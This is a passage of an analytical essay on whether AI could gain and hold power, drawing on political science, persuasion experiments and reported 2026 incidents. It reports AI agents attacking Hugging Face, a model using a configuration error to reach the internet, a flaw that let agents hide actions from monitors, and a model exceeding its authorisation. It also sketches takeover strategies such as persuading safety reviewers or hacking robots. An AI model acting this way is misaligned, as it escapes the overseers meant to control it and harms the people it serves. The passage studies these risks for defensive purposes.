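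Slow change might also give people time to respond. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that people who offer this reassurance keep moving the problem elsewhere. They expect the state to fix the economy, and culture and democratic institutions to fix the state. Some expect future AI to fix everything, but a powerful company or government will probably have set that AI's goals. The removal comparison is another reason for caution, because C may rise while people wait for clearer evidence. But they could also use that time to train staff and maintain alternatives, which would keep C down.

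*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether institutions serve people well enough today for their corrective mechanisms to work, which it argues the theory requires. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions serve people fairly well, and they acknowledge that states and economies have produced horrors. If the corrective mechanisms are already weak, people have less to lose but also fewer means of resisting.

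### Why the people AI harms might not unite

Even people who want to restrict AI may fail to act together. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, blame a split between those whose work AI is already replacing and those whose work it will replace later. The second group underestimates the danger and leaves the first to struggle alone. In 2022, for example, some illustrators warned about image generators while others waited to see. Within a year, the generators had improved so much that many artists lost their income.

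Their model is a series of battles between a pro-human movement in m parts and an AI replacement movement in n parts. The replacement movement has s times the total strength of the other, and each side divides its strength equally among its parts. The pro-human side wins any one battle with probability

1/(1 + sm/n).

Each victory moves the front forward by one part and each defeat moves it back, until one side has no ground left. Suppose the replacement movement is united (n = 1) and twice as strong (s = 2). The pro-human movement wins the whole conflict about 33% of the time if it is united, and about 17% of the time if it is split into three parts.

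Members may still refuse to unite, because joining requires an immediate sacrifice and the benefit comes later. A member gains by joining if the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the value they place on winning, exceeds that sacrifice. In the example, uniting the three parts raises the chance by about 17 percentage points. If the sacrifice is 10, someone who values victory at 100 gains by joining, since the expected benefit is about 17. Someone who values it at only 50, perhaps because the threat seems distant, expects a benefit of about 8 and stays out. Members who believe the movement will lose whatever they do also stay out, which makes defeat more likely.

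Park and Tegmark call their historical support for these predictions preliminary. Their model allows for members who would be worse off if their own side won, and dependence on AI could put many people in that position. A translator who has lost most of her commissions to AI may also rely on it for medical advice and her children's lessons, so a ban could hurt her as much as further automation would.

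### How removable AI was in 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 800 million. *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* (Pygas, 2026) reports that when the US government forced a model off the market in June 2026, Anthropic objected to recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Developers also rely on AI more in their own work. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers gave AI agents longer and more complex tasks between January and August, and that agents took over some troubleshooting from support teams. But C depends on what users would lose, which user counts don't measure.

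Many users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Some said that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. The protests delayed its removal by about six months, until 13 February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew it again despite renewed protests. By then only 0.1% of daily users still chose GPT-4o, according to AI CERTS's *OpenAI Access Tightened*, but most users didn't pay and so could no longer select it. Newer models could do most of the same tasks, so the protesters' attachment looks more like loyalty than dependence, though a misaligned AI might still find such loyalty useful.

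The clearest case of a rapid withdrawal is Claude Fable 5, whose recall Anthropic objected to. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

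Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its new model and had to make concessions. The Geek, citing Politico, says Anthropic agreed to strengthen its detection of risks, cooperate with the government on new releases and report malicious activity. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* adds that the returning model had a stricter filter, which wrongly blocked some ordinary programming requests and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. The episode shows that a state can have a model withdrawn within hours if the developer obeys. It is weaker evidence about dependence, because customers had had only three days to build on Fable 5 and could go back to older models.

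After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI chose to pause reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it meant to release, and to hold back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that extra monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Experts told Fortune, for *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that investigating the attack had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing, not counting the pause. A pause also gives competitors time to catch up, a point PYMNTS makes in the title of its article *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors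 the Gas*.

OpenAI paused work again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the pause covered training and internal use of its most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned and has not published the amount.

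*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that theories of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted AI progress. These pauses show that a developer will interrupt that progress at considerable expense when the danger is visible. But the pauses were short, and in August OpenAI kept working on customer products. OpenAI mostly stopped models that no outside customer yet relied on. Nobody has tested what would happen if a government ordered hospitals, banks and software companies to stop using every advanced model at once.

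People also have to notice a danger before they can act on it. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security violation is false. But METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified this. In the removal comparison, hidden misconduct keeps q low, which makes people less willing to accept C.

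### Who could hold out longer

An AI that needs human operators, suppliers and customers can also lose from a breakdown in cooperation. Today, it would be in a weak position if cooperation stopped. OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they rarely did high-level planning. Electricity workers could stop a data centre much faster than most businesses would fail without AI. A developer that lost its customers would also struggle to pay for the computers that run the AI.

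An AI that stops working doesn't go hungry. A stored copy can wait for years, unless someone deletes or retrains it or its goals are urgent. Meanwhile, the people who relied on it might run out of medicine or food. Whether they can hold out depends on whether they can manage without the AI for as long as it takes to replace it. Hospitals that can work by hand for 30 days can refuse the AI's terms if a replacement takes 10 days, but if it takes 60, they will probably have to take the AI back.

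The longer people rely on AI, the less time they tend to be able to manage without it. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which people delegate more because AI is more efficient, lose their own abilities as a result, and become progressively less able to resist. Competition between developers can make it quicker to replace an AI, as long as people trust the replacement. If they distrusted every advanced model, they would have to return to older software or human labour.

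A misaligned AI would have little reason to stop working while people could still replace it, because refusing to work would reveal that it was dangerous and so raise q. It would do better to keep working and let people's alternatives decay. Its users could slow that decay by occasionally switching it off, much as hospitals test their emergency generators. They would then learn how much disruption removal would cause, and their staff would get some practice at working without it.

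## Persuasion as a substitute for force

People may also leave an AI in power because they see no reason to remove it, even if they could easily do so. A ruler whom nobody wanted to remove would not need most of the guards, purges and payments that make up the cost of holding power. Many rulers have tried to make fewer people want to remove them by managing what people know and believe. An AI might do this better, since in recent experiments AI systems changed people's political opinions more than skilled human persuaders did.

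Rulers use persuasion for three purposes. The first is to convince the public that they are competent or have a right to rule. The second is to keep officials and soldiers loyal, especially when the public is hostile. The third is to stop opponents from learning how many other people share their opposition.

A ruler can keep opponents ignorant of their own numbers without changing anyone's opinion of him. Suppose 70% of a city's people want him gone, and each of them would protest if they thought at least half the city agreed. If they all guess that only 30% do, they all stay at home. Broadcasting an honest opinion poll could bring them out to protest the next day, even though they would learn nothing new about the ruler. Officers deciding whether to join a coup also have to guess how many others share their view.

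Many Romanians disliked their communist dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, for years, but he was protected because they could not see that others did too. He lost that protection on 21 December 1989, when he addressed a huge rally in Bucharest that his officials had organised as a show of support. Part of the crowd began to jeer, and viewers across the country saw him falter before the live broadcast cut out. He fled by helicopter the next day, as the army changed sides.

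### Ruling through managed information

The typical dictator of the twentieth century ruled by fear, killing or imprisoning thousands of people. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that this kind of dictator has largely given way to one who uses propaganda to convince the public that he is competent, and who censors or buys off the minority informed enough to know better. Their data on recent autocracies show less violence and more effort to conceal the repression that remains.

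Guriev and Treisman (2020) model this mathematically in *A theory of informational autocracy*. Citizens can't directly observe whether their leader is competent, so they infer it from their living standards, propaganda and what the informed minority says in independent media. They overthrow a leader they judge incompetent.

A simplified example shows what propaganda can achieve. Suppose citizens start out 60% sure that their leader is competent and will overthrow him if that falls below 50%. They expect a bad economic year 20% of the time under a competent leader and 60% of the time under an incompetent one. After one bad year, the probability that he is competent drops to

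(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 33%,

and he falls. Now suppose propaganda convinces people that foreign sanctions would cause a bad year 50% of the time even under a competent leader. The first bad year then lowers the probability only to 56%, and it takes three in a row to bring it below half.

In this example, propaganda gains the leader two years, but it cannot protect him from a long slump. *How Modern Dictators Survive*, an earlier paper by Guriev and Treisman, similarly found that incompetent dictators can survive as long as economic shocks are not too large. Rulers who rely on censorship spend relatively more on it and on propaganda in hard times. Persuasion is therefore part of the cost of holding power, and it can become more expensive just when the ruler is short of money.

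These rulers also keep their police. They may use considerable violence against ethnic insurgents, and they punish journalists while disguising the reason. Little visible violence is weak evidence that persuasion has replaced force, because people may stay at home for fear of the police, who then rarely need to act.

### What Chinese censors remove

Researchers can study what a government censors to find out which beliefs it worries about most. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) wrote software that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors could read them, and then checked repeatedly which posts had disappeared. They analysed a random sample of about 127,000 of the 3.7 million posts, covering 85 topics that ranged from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular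 video game.

King and colleagues found that the censors removed posts about events that might bring people together, whether those posts praised the state or attacked it. This suggests that the censors wanted to prevent collective action. If they had wanted to protect the state's reputation, they would mainly have removed criticism.

Their main test compared how often censors removed posts during surges of discussion and at other times. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, the removal rate rose by 27 percentage points during surges about events that could lead to collective action. It fell by 1 point during surges about policy and by 4 points during surges about other news. During the events that could lead to collective action, censors removed about 80% of both critical and supportive posts, whereas a government that only wanted to be popular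 would have kept the supportive ones.

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, doubt that Chinese censors are so relaxed about criticism. They point out that the government sometimes invites the public to comment on its policies, so censors may tolerate criticism mainly where officials have asked for it. But this doesn't explain why censors would delete praise.

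Hiding opponents from one another also took a lot of labour. King and colleagues reported that individual sites employed up to 1,000 censors. They estimated that there were also 20,000–50,000 internet police and monitors, and 250,000–300,000 "50 cent party members", whom the government used to influence online discussion. A ruler who depends on so many people to manage information has to keep them obedient too.

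### Giving students the uncensored internet

Censors have an easier job if few people look for what they hide. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this on students at two universities in Beijing. They recruited 1,807 students, set aside 331 who already used tools to get around censorship, and divided the other 1,476 at random. From December 2015, about two thirds had free use of such a tool for 18 months. Some students also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news, first through newsletters and then through four quizzes, each worth $2.50, with answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

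Access alone made almost no difference. Only 55% of the students who received the tool without encouragement activated it, compared with an 86% activation rate among students who won a free video-streaming account. Fewer than 5% of the tool's active users regularly read foreign news. Among encouraged students who had activated the tool, the paid quizzes raised the time spent reading the *New York Times* from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. Students kept reading it after the payments stopped, and about 23% of those with both access and encouragement later paid to keep the tool.

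Reading foreign news changed the students' views. Chen and Yang ranked the students on their knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and plans taken together, and the median student with access and encouragement moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. These students trusted the government 21.3% less than unexposed students and were 64% more likely to plan to study abroad, according to Stanford's SCCEI summary, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* But they were no more likely to plan to protest, and they spread little of what they learned. When a student who read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it.

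Most of the students already had doubts about the government, but they did not look for more reasons to doubt it. Before the experiment, about 69% would not say that they completely trusted it, and the figure was nearly the same when the survey method concealed individual answers.

Publishing the truth about a ruler may do little if hardly anyone looks for it, and a deceptive AI could benefit from the same lack of interest. However, this protection lasts only until someone finds a way to raise interest. Chen and Yang estimated that if every student received both access to the news and encouragement to read it, the news would reach the whole student population.

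### Propaganda that few people believe

Some propaganda is too crude to convince anyone. Many Chinese citizens ridicule the evening news on state television, which has kept its stiff style despite frequent calls for reform. In *Propaganda as Signaling*, Huang (2015) argues that the government benefits from broadcasting it anyway, because being able to impose it on the whole country shows strength. He found that Chinese students with more exposure to political education were no more satisfied with the system of government, but were more likely to think the regime was good at maintaining control and less willing to take part in dissent. These students may have differed from the others in other ways, so the finding does not prove that the lessons deterred them.

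In *Propaganda, Presumed Influence, and Collective Protest*, Huang and Cruz (2022) conclude from an experiment that propaganda may control dissent better by influencing how people see one another than by changing their own views. Someone who doesn't believe the evening news may still suspect that everyone else does, and so expect to protest alone.

A ruler can therefore be both unpopular and fairly safe. But his safety depends on a reputation for strength, which can vanish in an afternoon, as Ceaușescu's did. Lost trust is also hard to win back. UC Merced's *Study*, a university report on Huang's research, says rumours against the Chinese government lowered people's trust in it, and official rebuttals usually did little to restore that trust.

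### How persuasive AI is

A conversation with an AI can shift political opinions considerably, at least for a while. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after conversations that averaged nine minutes. The models moved opinion by about 9 points on average, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by about 16.

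The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive methods also tended to make the models less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether their partner was human. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, randomly chosen members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, winners of an online persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI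 moved it by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

The AI was more persuasive than human debaters mainly because it said more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

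Talking to an AI also changed what people did. In one of the four experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions under their own names. A conversation with an AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 points in another.

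The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were different from those that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. A ruler who needed active helpers might therefore gain more by mobilising existing supporters than by converting opponents.

These effects faded. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the comparison with skilled humans again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect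 on a new decision about donating.

### From a changed opinion to lasting control

A ruler who relied on persuasion would have to keep persuading people. Suppose everyone talks to the ruler's AI once a month, each conversation moves a person 13 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives to the next month. If the effects add up, the shift eventually varies between about 9 points just before a conversation and 22 just after one. Nobody has tested whether they do, and people might instead grow bored or suspicious.

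AI would make this much repetition practical. Holding a 14-minute conversation every month with each of 50 million adults would take about 73,000 full-time human canvassers, but an AI could do it without any. It is less clear that people would take part. The participants in these experiments volunteered and were paid, and a ruler's most determined opponents would be the least likely to volunteer or accept payment.

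The experiments also left out rival persuaders. Suppose a conversation with either side's AI moves people 13 points towards that side. If the ruler's AI reaches 80% of the population and the opposition's reaches the other 20%, average opinion moves about 8 points in the ruler's favour. If each reaches half, average opinion does not move. The opposition might not need much money to compete. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one by training a second model to choose its best replies.

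If a ruler's persuasion works only without competition, the ruler still needs force to stop people from talking to rival AIs, which takes censors, obedient network companies and police. A misaligned AI might avoid some of this if most people already used it for advice, because it could make its opponents' case badly. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about developers, who could tilt a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

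The experiments also did not test the danger that people will discover the AI's deception. There is evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive, but learning that an AI wrote a message is very different from learning that it lied in order to take power. Someone who learns of the lie may start to doubt everything else the AI has said. On the other hand, the participants were talking to strangers, and people might forgive more in an AI they had known for years. Some users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which shows that people can form strong attachments to an AI.

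Officials and soldiers are harder to manage than survey participants because the ruler needs more from them than a signature. An officer ordered to fire on a crowd risks his life and his conscience, and may hear from his colleagues as well as from the ruler. An AI could tell each officer privately that all the others had agreed, but the lie would fail if the officers talked to each other. A single conversation that exposes the lie can start a shift in loyalty, and 20 officers form 190 pairs. If each pair has an independent 1% chance of discovering the lie, there is an 85% chance that at least one pair does.

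Persuasion may be more useful to an AI that nobody yet sees as a ruler. It might only need to convince a few safety staff that a worrying record had an innocent explanation, instead of winning over a population. The staff would be more suspicious than survey participants and could check the AI's claims, so the experiments probably overstate how easily it could persuade them.

The AI's chances would also depend heavily on how the staff made decisions. Suppose ten reviewers examine the record, and the AI has an independent 90% chance of convincing each of them. If it needs only a majority, it will almost certainly succeed. If any one reviewer can have it switched off, it has to convince all ten, and its chance of success falls to about 35%.

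## Automation that replaces the people who could refuse

Persuasion can fail if a single official who is able to stop the ruler refuses to cooperate. Automation avoids this by giving that official's job to a machine. Yoon's soldiers held back at the National Assembly, and Berlin's civil servants refused to work for Kapp. Both refusals mattered because nobody else could do those jobs in time.

### Loyal machines

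In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI would free rulers from this dependence. They assume AI systems that surpass top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers and manual workers. No such systems exist yet. A ruler who had them could command an army of machines that obeyed only him. AI officials could enforce laws against his opponents that governments now lack the staff to enforce, and AI workers could replace strikers. He could later replace even the allies who had helped him take power, so he would no longer need to reward them for their loyalty.

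Davidson and his co-authors describe several routes to this position. A head of state could openly insist that military AI obey him, since he is already the army's formal commander. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to him and have each generation pass that loyalty to the next, so that the army eventually bought a system loyal to him. A few people with sole access to the most capable AI could hack robots the army already had, or build weapons in factories with no human staff to raise the alarm.

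A coup can succeed with only part of an army, so none of these routes would require automating the whole army. Holding power would take much more automation. A ruler with robot soldiers and human electricity workers could still end up like Kapp, in control of the ministries but without electricity. To defeat a general strike, he would need machines that could do every essential job. Davidson and colleagues expect competition to drive automation in AI companies and armies. If those organisations automate before the rest of the economy, seizing power could become easier some years before holding it does so to any great extent.

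Machines do not have to obey a usurper. *AI-enabled coups* recommends training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several developers, and never letting one person direct enough of it to seize power. A robot that reliably refused to drag legislators out of their chamber would be a better safeguard than the soldiers in Seoul, whose restraint nobody could have counted on. But it is hard to decide what the robot should do when, for example, a president and a court disagree about what is legal. Thousands of human soldiers make that decision during the coup, whereas a few people make most of it for machines in advance, possibly in a hurry during a war.

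### When the AI acts for itself

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write mainly about human coup leaders, but they mention the danger that those leaders might use misaligned AI systems that were hiding their real goals. Such a coup could succeed for a while, until the systems seized power themselves. A dictator who had replaced all his human supporters would then have nobody to defend him. Compaoré could at least play his presidential guard off against the regular army, but this dictator would have no second force to use against the AI systems.

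A misaligned AI that ran the machines itself would avoid that problem, and it would not need anyone to plant a secret loyalty in them. However, its copies might not stay loyal to one another.

In other ways, a misaligned AI would be in a worse position than a human leader. A president can order the army to buy robots and demand that the robots obey him. An AI has no such authority, so it would have to hack the robots, work through a human front or wait for people to put it in charge of them.

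Most of the proposed safeguards would work against both human usurpers and a misaligned AI. Auditors looking for a hidden loyalty might also find a hidden goal, and an army that bought its AI systems from several developers would be harder for one AI to capture. But limiting how many robots any one officer commands would achieve little if the same AI ran all of them.

An automated army could also remain vulnerable to hacking after the seizure. *AI-enabled coups* points out that if AI from one company designed most military systems, those systems might share the same software flaws, and a hacker could take over many at once. An AI that gained its army by exploiting such flaws would have to find and repair the remaining ones before a rival used them. The risk of hacking might be smaller than the risk of mutiny it replaced, but controlling it would still take constant effort.

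### Rulers who gain nothing from their people

Automation could also remove a ruler's reasons for looking after the population. In their *intelligence curse* series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that once AI does the work, states and companies will lose their incentive to care about ordinary people. The name comes from the resource curse, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes as the hypothesis that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to be less free and less developed.

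Drago's argument in *The Intelligence Curse* is similar to Kulveit and colleagues' point about states that live on oil revenue, but it concentrates on returns to investment. Suppose a state spends $150,000 on a child's education and later collects an extra $400,000 in tax from the adult's higher earnings. Even a selfish ruler would pay for the schooling. If AI takes the jobs it led to and the extra tax falls to $20,000, the state loses money on the schooling. Drago expects rulers in this position to stop paying for education, wages and welfare, which would leave people unable to support themselves. If such a ruler also had automated forces, in the selectorate model he would need to pay hardly any supporters.

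The argument is weaker where people already have power over the government. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has spent much of the revenue on its citizens. Supporting people would also become more affordable if AI made a country much richer. If national income grew tenfold, a standard of living that now takes 30% of it would take 3%. A ruler who cared even slightly about the population or feared a revolt might pay that.

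A misaligned AI might not care about people at all. While it needed workers, it would have a practical reason to keep hospitals open and food in the shops. Once it could do without their labour, its only reason might be to avoid provoking people who could still damage it. This loss of incentive, known as the intelligence curse, is therefore more dangerous under a misaligned AI than under most human rulers.

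### Facial recognition and protest in China

Governments already use AI to control their populations, though human police still make the arrests. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 study of facial recognition in China by Beraja, Kao and colleagues. They searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. They matched these to 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats that news outlets reported between 2014 and 2020.

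Local governments bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The agencies that bought AI also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It is harder to tell whether the AI reduced unrest, because the places with the most unrest bought the most AI. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which officials can't control. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. The researchers tested whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect in prefectures that had already bought a lot of policing AI.

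One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of favourable weather on protests by about a quarter, and combining AI with cameras cut it by at least half. If favourable weather would normally bring eight extra protests, it would bring about six with the additional AI and no more than four with cameras as well. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by schools, hospitals and other non-security bodies reduced unrest.

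The evidence is good but not conclusive. The main estimate for AI without cameras narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level, though it reaches it when the researchers control for population. Prefectures that bought more policing AI may also have changed their policing in ways that are missing from the data. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

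They also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that desk officers made up a larger share of the new recruits. The software took over some patrol work, but the forces still needed staff to interpret its results. This kind of automation reduces the number of people who could refuse an order but does not eliminate them.

*AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), says surveillance has made it significantly harder for dissidents to organise anonymously. Its main example is Xinjiang, where the authorities combine biometric records, phone tracking and automated risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population.

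Repression can also make a government's AI less accurate. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that frightened citizens hide their opinions, which leaves the government with less useful data for training it. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes his finding, from an experiment and Chinese censorship data, that AI censors become less accurate as past censorship and repression increase. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that users keep inventing puns and euphemisms to evade detection. It suggests that governments could train their censors on posts from freer platforms such as X, but this also has limits.

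Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold of suspicion, and loosening it catches more dissidents but also more innocent people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes this trade-off, which better data would not remove. Suppose a city of a million people has 1,000 dissident organisers. A strict threshold flags half the organisers and 0.1% of everyone else, so the police catch 500 organisers and about 1,000 innocent people. A looser one flags 90% of the organisers and 2% of everyone else, so the police catch 400 more organisers but also about 19,000 more innocent people, whose families may turn against the government. The article says this trade-off has led China to swing between tightening and abruptly loosening its controls.

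A misaligned AI might suffer less from these problems than the Chinese police do. Many people tell chatbots things they would never post in public, so an AI they trusted could learn who opposed it without guessing. They would probably stop confiding in it once it began to rule openly, and its information would then gradually become outdated.

Human checks can fail even while people are still in place. An officer who approves whatever the computer recommends is no more of an obstacle to a ruler than a machine would be. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems that governments use for surveillance, policing and military targeting, in countries from the United States to China. It found that users' failure to follow the procedures for human oversight was one of the features that helped authoritarian practices.

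### How many robots would it take to guard a country?

Software can identify opponents, but a ruler still needs some physical force to stop them. The old planning figure of 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants gives a rough idea of how much. A country of 340 million people, about the size of the United States, would need

340,000,000 × 20/1,000 = 6.8 million guards.

Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year. After n years they have made 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1) robots. The total reaches 6.8 million after about nine and a half years. If each robot works around the clock and so replaces three guards on eight-hour shifts, 2.3 million robots are enough, and making them takes about eight years.

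The starting figure of 10,000 robots a year is a rough one, based on an estimate by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, that current production is thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If production starts at 50,000 instead, reaching 6.8 million robots takes about seven years rather than nine and a half. The growth rate matters more. If production starts at 10,000 but grows by 50% a year instead of doubling, it takes about 14 years.

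Manufacturing on this scale is plausible. Output in the tenth year would be about five million robots, and the world's car factories make more than ten times as many vehicles every year. Cost might not prevent it either. *AI-enabled coups* cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. If each of the 6.8 million guards works 2,000 hours a year, they would cost about $245 billion a year at $18 an hour and less than $14 billion at $1.

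The calculation assumes, however, that the robots can do a guard's work, which today's robots cannot. A guard has to climb stairs, open doors, search a room and restrain someone without killing him. Keeping 6.8 million robots in service would also take about 1.4 million replacements a year if each lasts five years, and more than 350 million if each lasts a week. The robots need electricity, spare parts and chips too, and one that spends half the day charging replaces one and a half guards instead of three.

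The calculation also assumes that the ruler gets every robot. If nine out of ten go to warehouses, farms and homes, the ruler has to take control of those as well or wait more than three years longer. People might also react to seeing millions of robots under one system's control well before there were enough to guard a country.

The figure of 20 per 1,000 is a weak guide. Drones and surveillance might reduce the number of guards needed, but robots would lack the local knowledge that makes police useful, and they would not replace striking engineers or nurses.

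### When AI could do without people

To be safe from strikes, an AI would have to replace everyone who keeps it running, including miners, chip makers and electricians. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes testing whether AI systems and their machines could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and then chips, and find new materials when the old ones ran out. Cotra thinks a population of AI systems might pass this test within five years and is more likely than not to do so within ten.

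The test depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AI is. An AI that could run a power station in principle would still fail the test if humans ran all the power stations and there were too few robots to take over. Cotra expects this gap to be short, because companies that make AI and chips will race to automate their own work. She also expects a period in which nobody is sure how replaceable the last human workers are, so an AI could easily turn on them too early.

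In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the path to automation into three stages, based on what happens to an industry's output if either the people or the AI systems disappear:

- At *adequacy*, machines can produce something without people for the first time, even if output collapses.
- At *parity*, losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people would.
- At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left.

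Farming has not reached adequacy. Without modern machines, harvests would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall by 100%, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner can only slow a computer down. The following numbers illustrate the stages for an industry that produces 100 units with people and AI together:

| Stage | Output without AI | Output without people |
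|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 20 | 0 |
| Adequacy | 15 | 3 |
| Parity | 10 | 12 |
| Supremacy | 1 | 101 |

Cotra applies the stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories, power stations and everything else that AI physically needs. She expects research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would need far less data to learn new skills, including how to operate robots. She thinks production would then advance through the same stages as fast as people could install the AI and build enough machines for it to operate.

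For an AI trying to hold power, automating production matters more than automating research. If an AI could do all its own research but relied on human electricians, they could still stop it by refusing to work.

Adequacy in production would not be enough to protect the AI either. Suppose 10% of the world's AI chips fail each year and factories normally make enough to replace 40% of the stock. Without people, output falls to 3% of normal, which replaces only 1.2% of the original stock each year. The stock then shrinks to about 12% of its original size, where failures match the new supply. To keep the stock from shrinking, the AI would need a quarter of normal output, well above bare adequacy.

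Cotra thinks that by the time AI reached supremacy in production, every country would rely on a fully automated army, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. She thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control even earlier, while it still depended on people for important physical tasks.

### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra gives even odds, or slightly better, that it will happen within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, has a median estimate of 50 years. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it will happen within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never will. Giving their estimates equal weight puts the chance within ten years at between 25% and 30%.

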